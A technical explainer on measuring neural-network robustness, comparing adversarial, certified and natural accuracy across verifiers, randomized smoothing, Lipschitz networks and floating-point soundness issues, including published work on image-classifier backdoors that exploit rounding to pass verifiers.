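The difference is small partly because having few unstable neurons also helps gradient attacks. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient changes abruptly where they meet. With fewer unstable neurons there are usually fewer pieces in the ball, so PGD is less likely to get stuck. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. They also note that certified training often works about as well with a single-step attack as with a stronger one.

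Two CIFAR-10 networks with certified training allow a more direct comparison, because Tjeng and colleagues ran their complete verifier on them and Zhang and colleagues later retested them. The figures are percentages of test images.

| Measurement | Network for 2/255 | Network for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 60.86 | 27.07 |
| Accuracy under PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 51.77 | 23.48 |
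| Accuracy under their complete verifier used as an attack | 50.16 | 22.71 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts, Zhang and colleagues | 50.15 | 22.44 |
| Certified accuracy, Zhang and colleagues | 50.15 | 22.43 |

The older PGD attack missed counterexamples that the complete verifier found. The later gradient attacks missed no vulnerable images on the first network and at most one on the second. They also found counterexamples for more images than the complete verifier had, which was possible because the verifier had timed out on some. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore be a weaker attack than a thorough gradient search.

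This supports the view that branch-and-bound adds little on certified networks, but only when it follows very heavy gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues combined AutoAttack with two PGD attacks of 500 restarts each, so their result does not show how many counterexamples AutoAttack alone would have missed.

Melis and colleagues come closer to that comparison with AD-CERT, a training method that combines IBP with guidance from an adversarially trained network. They ran AutoAttack first and then used α,β-CROWN on the images it had not broken. No attack can break a certified image, so the difference between the two accuracies limits how much branch-and-bound could still lower the AutoAttack figure:

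| Dataset and radius | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AutoAttack missed counterexamples for at most two of the 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 it could have missed more, but we can't tell from the two accuracies how much of the gap between them is due to counterexamples and how much to timeouts. Researchers who already run AutoAttack and then a complete verifier could answer this without any extra computation, by reporting how many of the images that survived AutoAttack the verifier found counterexamples for.

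### Using the same attacks on every network

Mao and colleagues attacked the certified networks with branch-and-bound and the adversarially trained ones with AutoAttack, so the adversarial accuracies of the two types are not strictly comparable. If branch-and-bound is the stronger attack, it makes the certified networks look worse relative to the adversarially trained ones. But it may also time out on images that AutoAttack would have attacked successfully, which would make the certified networks look better.

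Sometimes the certified accuracy settles the comparison anyway. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial accuracy was 94.66% for the TAPS network and 93.83% for the PGD-trained network. A better attack could not reverse this order, because the TAPS network's certified accuracy was 93.95%, above the PGD-trained network's upper bound of 93.83%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the SABR network had an adversarial accuracy of 36.11%, compared with 35.93% for the PGD-trained network. The SABR network's certified accuracy was 35.34%, so AutoAttack might still break enough of the images that were neither certified nor broken to put it behind. Branch-and-bound might also break more images for the PGD-trained network, which would widen SABR's lead.

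A uniform test would run AutoAttack, PGD and branch-and-bound on every network with the same settings, and count an image as broken if any of them finds a counterexample. The main obstacle is that branch-and-bound is slow on adversarially trained networks, taking up to 84 days for the PGD-trained one at 2/255. With a random sample of 1,000 images and a limit of 200 seconds, the search would take at most about 40 hours. BaB-Attack's successful searches took less than 200 seconds on average on each of the six networks, although some searches would need more.

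The search would probably time out on most of those images, so the adversarial accuracy might hardly change. If a paper reported the accuracy after AutoAttack, the accuracy after branch-and-bound, and the number of timeouts, readers could see whether the extra search found more adversarial examples and how many images it left undecided.

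## Certified accuracy from random smoothing

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's arithmetic, which takes too long for very large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by building a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The certificate depends on the network only through how often it gives each answer, so the network can have any size or structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later papers use. They applied it to full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which no other certified method could handle at the time.

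### From votes to a radius

The noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and every colour value gets its own independent draw. If f is the original network, or base network, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) is most likely to return

Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for every picture closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

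R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof starts from the fact that changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base network would lose the most votes. It is one whose two classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its winning class keeps a share of

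Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example's worst case, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share of votes from 99% to 91%, and a change of length 1.16 reduces it to 50%. Any other base network keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds whatever else is true of f. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might be that worst-case network.

A bound on the runner-up's share, q, can give a larger radius:

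R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The simpler formula assumes that all remaining votes go to one rival, so q = 1 − p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class formula can certify a picture even when the winner has less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5 and bounds of 45% for the winner and 20% for the rival, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula cannot certify any radius.

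### Sampling, errors and abstention

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true probability.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

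The class needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to reach p = 0.99. If it won the same share of only 1,000 votes, or 991, the bound would be just under 0.98 and the radius about 1.0 instead of 1.16.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all n votes agree, the best bound is p = α^(1/n), where α is the allowed error rate. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, even if the picture's true radius is larger.

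Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on their GPU. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±4.4 points.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes. The program abstains if the votes for the two leading classes are too close to tell which class is more likely. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

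An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than R, which can leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes. In that case g is still correct, but the program abstains. Anyone who counts an abstention as a failure therefore needs a smaller radius, at which the top class keeps a clear majority.

### How the three accuracies change

Natural accuracy is now measured on the smoothed classifier, not on the base network with noise-free pictures, so it depends on σ and the number of votes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a natural accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

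A branch-and-bound run tests one radius chosen in advance, but smoothing gives each image its own radius R, so certified accuracy becomes a curve. Its value at radius r is the share of test images that the program classifies correctly with R ≥ r. The table gives CIFAR-10 percentages from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The base networks had Gaussian training, meaning ordinary training on images with added Gaussian noise.

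| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

The column for r = 0 is natural accuracy with abstentions counted as errors. The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5, so they don't show whether counterexamples exist at those radii. Papers often report the best result at each radius, which may combine several classifiers. In this table, 81.3% at r = 0 and 23.8% at r = 1 come from different rows.

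The certificates hold with high probability, not certainty. An error rate of 0.1% per image allows up to ten wrong certificates on average in 10,000 images, so the measured certified accuracy can slightly exceed the true robust accuracy. Cohen and colleagues therefore call it "approximate" certified accuracy. They also give a correction for this, which they found negligible at small error rates.

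To count against adversarial accuracy, an attack has to change the winner of the vote. A picture that fools the base network without noise may barely affect the network's answers on noisy copies. A suitable attack averages gradients over many noisy copies and then checks the result with a large new vote, since a small one could pick the wrong winner by chance. Cohen and colleagues used a PGD-style attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier to look for counterexamples beyond the certified radius and so test how much larger the certificates could have been.

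### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

A smoothing result at radius 0.5 and an IBP result at 8/255 describe balls of different shapes. In an ℓ∞ ball, all d colour values can change by ε at once, so its corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of

r = ε·√d

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and √3072 is about 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and 0.43 to cover 2/255. The example with R = 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ radius of just over 5/255. For ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, covering the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, well beyond the sampling limit for σ = 1.

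Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is even less useful. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole perturbation into one colour value. Mao and colleagues give a related reason why interval bounds work badly for ℓ2. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1, so it contains every possible picture.

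For a comparison in the same norm, they used results from Adaptive Randomised Smoothing, a method by Lyu and colleagues that splits the noise between two stages and certifies ℓ∞ robustness. These are its best CIFAR-10 results at each radius, next to MTL-IBP:

| Method | Natural | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, trained for 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | |
| MTL-IBP, trained for 8/255 | 54.28% | | 35.41% |
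| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 65.47% | 51.98% | 8.96% |
| Adaptive smoothing, σ = 1.5 | 39.86% | 31.41% | 14.57% |

Mao and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it probably makes smoothing look weaker than it is. Sun and colleagues trained a network with σ = 0.25 that has 59.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so the network's certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 59.3%, seven points above adaptive smoothing. Another of their networks has 23.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, and that ball contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. MTL-IBP still leads by about 5 points at 2/255 and 12 points at 8/255.

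### Average certified radius

Many smoothing papers summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius with one number, the average certified radius (ACR). ACR is the mean of R over the test set, with R set to zero for every image the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve.

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR, because a few very easy images can offset many failures. They prove this with a classifier that always returns the same class. Every vote agrees, so on images of that class the radius equals the sampling limit. With K equally common classes, the ACR is that limit divided by K, which grows without bound as the number of votes increases.

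But the growth is very slow. On ten classes with σ = 1, the constant classifier would need about 150 million votes per image to reach an ACR of 0.534, which Gaussian training achieves with 100,000. The theorem shows a flaw in the definition, but a constant classifier is unlikely to win a CIFAR-10 comparison this way.

A second example needs few votes. On two equally common classes, with σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compared the constant classifier with one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image:

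| Votes per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier is wrong on half the images, yet it leads in average certified radius (ACR) at 50 votes, falls behind at 100, and leads again at 200 and above. A ranking by ACR can therefore depend on the number of votes.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, since increases in p below one half add nothing.

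To test whether this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training to favour easy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images on which the network did badly under noise, which at σ = 0.5 were 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then trained more often on the easiest remaining images and searched for noise of the same length that would still fool the network. The next table compares the result with Gaussian training and CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR. The last four columns give certified accuracy in percent.

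| Training, σ = 0.5 | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The new method has the highest ACR but the lowest accuracy at r = 0, more than nine points below Gaussian training. CAT-RS has the same weakness to a lesser degree. At this noise level, most of the new method's loss came from adding the search for difficult noise. Discarding hard images without that search left accuracy at r = 0 at 68.4%.

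A defender of ACR could argue that the new network's certified accuracy at r = 1.5 is three times that of Gaussian training, so someone who needs protection at that distance should prefer the new network. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress at large radii, but they object to declaring an overall winner from ACR, which seven of the 13 papers they surveyed did without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

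They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when papers use the same number of votes and the same error rate. When these differ, they recommend reporting the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with many votes. Readers can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for fewer votes without running the network again. For one of their networks with σ = 1, certifying r = 0.5 with 100 votes and a 1% error rate requires a true p of about 0.81. The network reaches this on 31.6% of images, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% at 100,000 votes.

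### Adapting the noise and reducing the votes

No single σ works best at every radius, so one improvement is to choose σ separately for each picture. But an attacker could then change the picture in a way that also changes σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to choose the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certification gets half of the allowed error rate.

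On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise. These gains are relative, so a 15.6% gain on a certified accuracy of 50% would be 7.8 percentage points. Inference takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the noisy runs with an analytic calculation on the network's class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than the picture. This cuts the computation per image nearly tenfold, and they report stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method also doesn't require training on noisy pictures.

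### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Other networks give ℓ2 certificates without any sampling. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's scores can change:

‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖

Here s(x) is the list of all class scores. The margin falls fastest when the correct score drops and a rival's score rises by the same amount, so a change of length r can lower it by at most √2·L·r. The certified radius is therefore

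R = m(x, y)/(√2·L)

The cat picture from the first section, with a margin of 0.5, gets a radius of 0.35 if L = 1. That is about 90/255, so the picture counts as certified at 72/255 but not at 108/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that computing the radius takes only one run of the network. The certificate is deterministic, natural accuracy is again measured on the network itself, and ordinary gradient attacks apply. As with smoothing, each image gets its own radius.

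Random smoothing and Lipschitz networks both rely on a limit on how fast a classifier's scores can change with its input. Smoothing gives Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, and Cohen and colleagues' two-class radius follows from that. A Lipschitz network has the limit built into its layers, so its certificate doesn't have to be estimated from votes.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually far too large. Researchers therefore design each layer to have a constant of at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. They also train for large margins, but a large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. On one CIFAR-10 picture, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2 lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L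 = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

The certificate is valid only if L is an upper bound, and programming or rounding errors can make the computed L too small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program with a machine-checked proof that it computes the bound correctly. The program also uses the last layer's weights to calculate a separate constant for each pair of classes, and these constants can replace √2·L.

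*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales these networks to two billion parameters. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features and uses training updates that keep the matrices orthogonal. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of AOL, an earlier design with nearly orthogonal layers. All figures are percentages, and the radii are in ℓ2.

| Network | Natural | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
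|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Larger LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without the generated images, AOL still leads at the largest radius, so the ranking again depends on the radius. Even a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, is slightly too small to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, although the radii here are numerically much larger than the ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

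Smoothing still certifies more images at larger ℓ2 radii. The σ = 0.25 network with 59.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 beats even the larger LipNeXt, which reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The smoothed network's certificates have a small chance of error because they rely on sampling. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier in 2019, but LipNeXt needs one run of the network per certificate, while the smoothed classifier needs about 100,000.

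## Checking that a certificate holds for the network as it is run

If certified accuracy exceeds adversarial accuracy on the same network and images, or if an attack produces a valid counterexample for a certified image, there is an error somewhere.

Finding such a conflict can require comparing the results image by image, because the two percentages can look consistent even when a conflict exists. In the hundred-image example, one of the 60 certified images could also be among the 12 broken ones, and certified accuracy would still be 60%, below the adversarial accuracy of 68%.

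The usual cascade of attacks and verifiers prevents this comparison, because it removes the images that an attack has already broken before the verifier runs. Certified accuracy then cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, however faulty the verifier is. Running the verifier on some of the broken images too solves this problem. A sound verifier may find a counterexample or reach no conclusion on these images, but it must never certify them.

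### Finding the cause

When a certified image has a counterexample, there are five possible causes to check, in this order:

1. The attack and the verifier used different weights or preprocessing. Run a few unaltered images through both copies of the network and compare all the class scores, since the predicted classes can agree even when the weights differ.
2. They used different radii. Find the largest difference between the counterexample and the original picture, on the verifier's pixel scale.
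3. The verifier has a bug. Try another verifier on the same image, and try the first one on problems with known answers.
4. The counterexample is invalid. Load the saved picture, check that it lies in the ball and run the network on it again without the attack program.
5. Rounding changed the result. Recompute the margin at the counterexample in higher precision. If the sign changes, or the margin is only about a millionth below zero, rounding is the likely cause.

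Saving a counterexample as an ordinary image file can make it invalid. At ε = 0.1, each colour value may change by up to 25.5 levels out of 255. An ordinary file stores only whole levels, so a change of 25.5 becomes either 26, which is outside the ball, or 25, which may no longer fool the network. Saving the exact floating-point values avoids this.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of how often verifiers go wrong. Ladner and colleagues report the results of 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows six of them:

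| Tool | Correct results | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The count of incorrect results includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early-stage tool, produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, which its developer has since fixed. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Only Agate had incorrect results on the certified-training benchmark described earlier.

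A tool earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. If one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, the second tool had to provide its counterexample, and the organizers ran the network on it themselves.

Since 2026, the competition rules have required a counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly. Earlier competitions allowed it to violate them by a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the ball. A network can be robust at ε = 0.1 and have a counterexample at 0.10001, so under those rules two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

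The organizers kept a separate tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for the network's output, because the same network can give slightly different scores in different programs. Suppose a tool finds a picture and computes its margin as −0.00003, but the organizers' program computes +0.00002. The tool still gets full points, since its counterexample may be mathematically valid. But the picture is too doubtful to count against another tool's proof, so the organizers penalize neither tool.

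Using one fixed program makes these decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program also rounds. A different program could give a different result for pictures extremely close to the boundary.

### Problems with known answers

A false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems whose answers are known in advance. One of them, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. Half of the puzzles are solvable, and a network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle is solvable. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, gave 14 incorrect results on this benchmark and none on the other benchmarks.

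SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result and NeuralSAT's other eight incorrect results were on this benchmark.

Benchmarks without known counterexamples are a weaker test of whether a tool's proofs are correct. For one set of 200 problems on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the designers had removed nearly all images on which PGD attacks succeeded. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full score. Its 77 extra proofs may be correct, but this benchmark can't confirm that.

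### How rounding enters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in single precision and 16 in double precision, and round after nearly every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in double precision:

10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ = 0

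10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 = 2020

In the first line, 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears.

A neural network adds up thousands of products in each layer. Graphics processors split these sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size. Because of rounding, the same picture may then get slightly different scores on its own and in a batch of 100. The proofs usually ignore these differences. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

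Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can produce false certificates even for networks that nobody has tampered with. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and for each network took 32 images that Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier had certified. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched the certified ball around it for an image that the network misclassified because of rounding. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

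The results depended heavily on how the network was computed. A fast method called Winograd, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. The other four methods had between 8 and 18 each, out of 64 cases. A certificate that holds on one machine can therefore fail on another, even when the network's weights are the same.

The looser bounds of CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave some protection against false certificates. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for the darkened images. This protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's proof was false.

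### Ordinary and manipulated networks

For ordinary networks, rounding has little effect on certified accuracy, far less than sampling error and timeouts. The darkened images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and few test images are that close. As a rough guide, if the worst margins in a test set were spread evenly between −5 and 5, only one image in 50,000 would be within 10⁻⁴ of zero.

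Murray tested this on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The certificates came from the formally verified Lipschitz certifier from the previous section, which calculates in exact fractions. A PGD search found no counterexample for any certified test image at the usual radii. Counterexamples existed for specially chosen images, but only at ℓ2 radii up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, which keeps only about three digits, they appeared at radii up to 9 × 10⁻³, so certificates are less reliable on low-precision hardware.

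An attacker who can choose the weights can make more certificates fail. Murray altered the three networks so that rounding errors became much larger, while natural accuracy fell by less than two points. The certifier could not detect the change, because in exact arithmetic the networks were almost the same as before. The same search now found counterexamples for 24 certified test images on MNIST (0.25% of the certificates), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). A better search might find more.

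Zombori and colleagues produced a more extreme failure by adding a hidden backdoor to the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had measured a true robust accuracy of 95.62%. With the backdoor, a small change to one corner pixel changed the network's answer on every test image. The verifier still reported a robust accuracy of 95.62%, although the true value was now zero.

That backdoor relied on rounding inside the verifier's solver, which a more careful verifier can avoid. Szász and colleagues built networks that pass even verifiers whose own arithmetic is sound, but misbehave in one particular environment, for instance at a certain precision or with a certain order of additions. A test on the verifier's computer may therefore miss the problem.

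Researchers who train their own networks for a benchmark can treat rounding as a minor source of error. That assumption is unsafe for a regulator or company that checks networks from outside developers, because a certificate based on exact arithmetic gives no protection against a developer who exploits rounding.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Jia and Rinard reject allowing for rounding errors by verifying a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, for example by proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Their reasons are that nobody knows in advance how large the errors can be, and that a manipulated network can make them much larger.

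A sound fix needs a proven limit on the rounding error. Murray's certifier checks that

m(x, y) > K·ε + D

K bounds how fast the margin can fall in exact arithmetic, and D bounds how much rounding can change the result anywhere in the ball. For the cat picture, with a margin of 0.5, a K of 1.41 and a radius of 0.3, the first term is about 0.42, so the certificate holds as long as D is below about 0.08. On the manipulated networks, D was so large that the certifier certified nothing at the usual radii.

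The table shows how this affects the three ordinary networks in single precision. All figures are certified accuracies in percent, and the radii are in ℓ2. For the last column, Murray used measurements from a double-precision run of each network to tighten D.

| Dataset and radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
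| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Most of the drop on CIFAR-10 probably comes from a loose bound on the rounding error rather than from half the original certificates being false, because the PGD search found no counterexample for any of them.

Verifiers based on linear relaxation can lose even more certificates. Murray also tested one from the ERAN toolkit, on smaller ℓ∞ balls. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test included only part of the rounding. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates. Running the deployed network in double precision would therefore avoid the loss, but predictions would be slower.

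These proofs still depend on how the network runs. Murray's proof assumes standard floating-point arithmetic, which some software and hardware do not follow exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that rounding the results to such multiples removes the differences between implementations.

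To defend against their own backdoor with less computation, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its value. Natural accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The backdoor should stop working in about half of the altered copies. In a copy where it still worked, the verifier found it on 98.3% of the test images. This defence targets one attack, so it doesn't replace a sound bound.

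### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people usually have to trust a proof of robustness without checking it. Some researchers are therefore building verifiers that write out their proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

For the first branch-and-bound example, such a proof would list the split at x = 0 and a multiplier β of 1 for each case, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 in both cases. The checker only has to confirm these two bounds, which it can do in exact fractions, and check that the two cases cover the whole interval. It doesn't have to repeat the search that found the split and the multipliers.

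A checker of this kind catches bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it misses rounding errors in the deployed network unless the proof covers those too. The certifier that Murray tested had a machine-checked correctness proof and used exact fractions, yet it still issued false certificates for the manipulated networks.

### Replaying counterexamples where the network runs

Whoever deploys the network can also rerun every counterexample on the deployment hardware and software, with the same precision and batch size. If a counterexample works there, the deployed network is not robust on that image, even if it has been certified as robust. If the counterexample works only on the verifier's computer, the image should count as undecided unless a proof covers the arithmetic used in deployment.

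Attacking the deployed network can also expose false certificates. The certified images with the smallest proven margins are a sensible place to start, because rounding is most likely to matter there.

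## Reading the gaps between the three numbers

Natural accuracy minus certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly but that the verifier has not proved robust. Adversarial accuracy splits this gap into two parts:

natural − certified = (natural − adversarial) + (adversarial − certified)

The first part is the broken images, for which an attack has found a counterexample. No verifier can certify them, so only a different network would help. The second part is the undecided images, which more computing time might resolve. In the hundred-image example, the 20-point gap consists of 12 broken images and 8 undecided ones.

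### Eight networks on CIFAR-10

The table applies this to the networks that Mao and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. All figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈0 | 16.26 | ≈72 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈0 | 16.76 | ≈72 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
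| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 10.32 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 11.82 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 12.30 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 10.96 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 11.13 | 3.28 |

EDAC has the highest natural accuracy and beats PGD by one image on adversarial accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP has the smallest gap between natural and certified accuracy, 10.5 points, but its natural and adversarial accuracies are the second lowest in the table. A small gap only means that the measurements agree. The PGD network classifies more images correctly under attack than the CROWN-IBP network does without an attack.

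All eight networks lose between 10 and 17 points of accuracy to attacks, but they differ far more in how many images are left undecided. With so many images undecided, the PGD network could be more robust than the MTL-IBP network or much less robust.

In the other four settings the sizes of the gaps vary a lot. Each cell gives natural, adversarial and certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and radius | PGD | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
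|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 99.58 / 98.95 / ≈0 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 99.51 / 95.02 / ≈0 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
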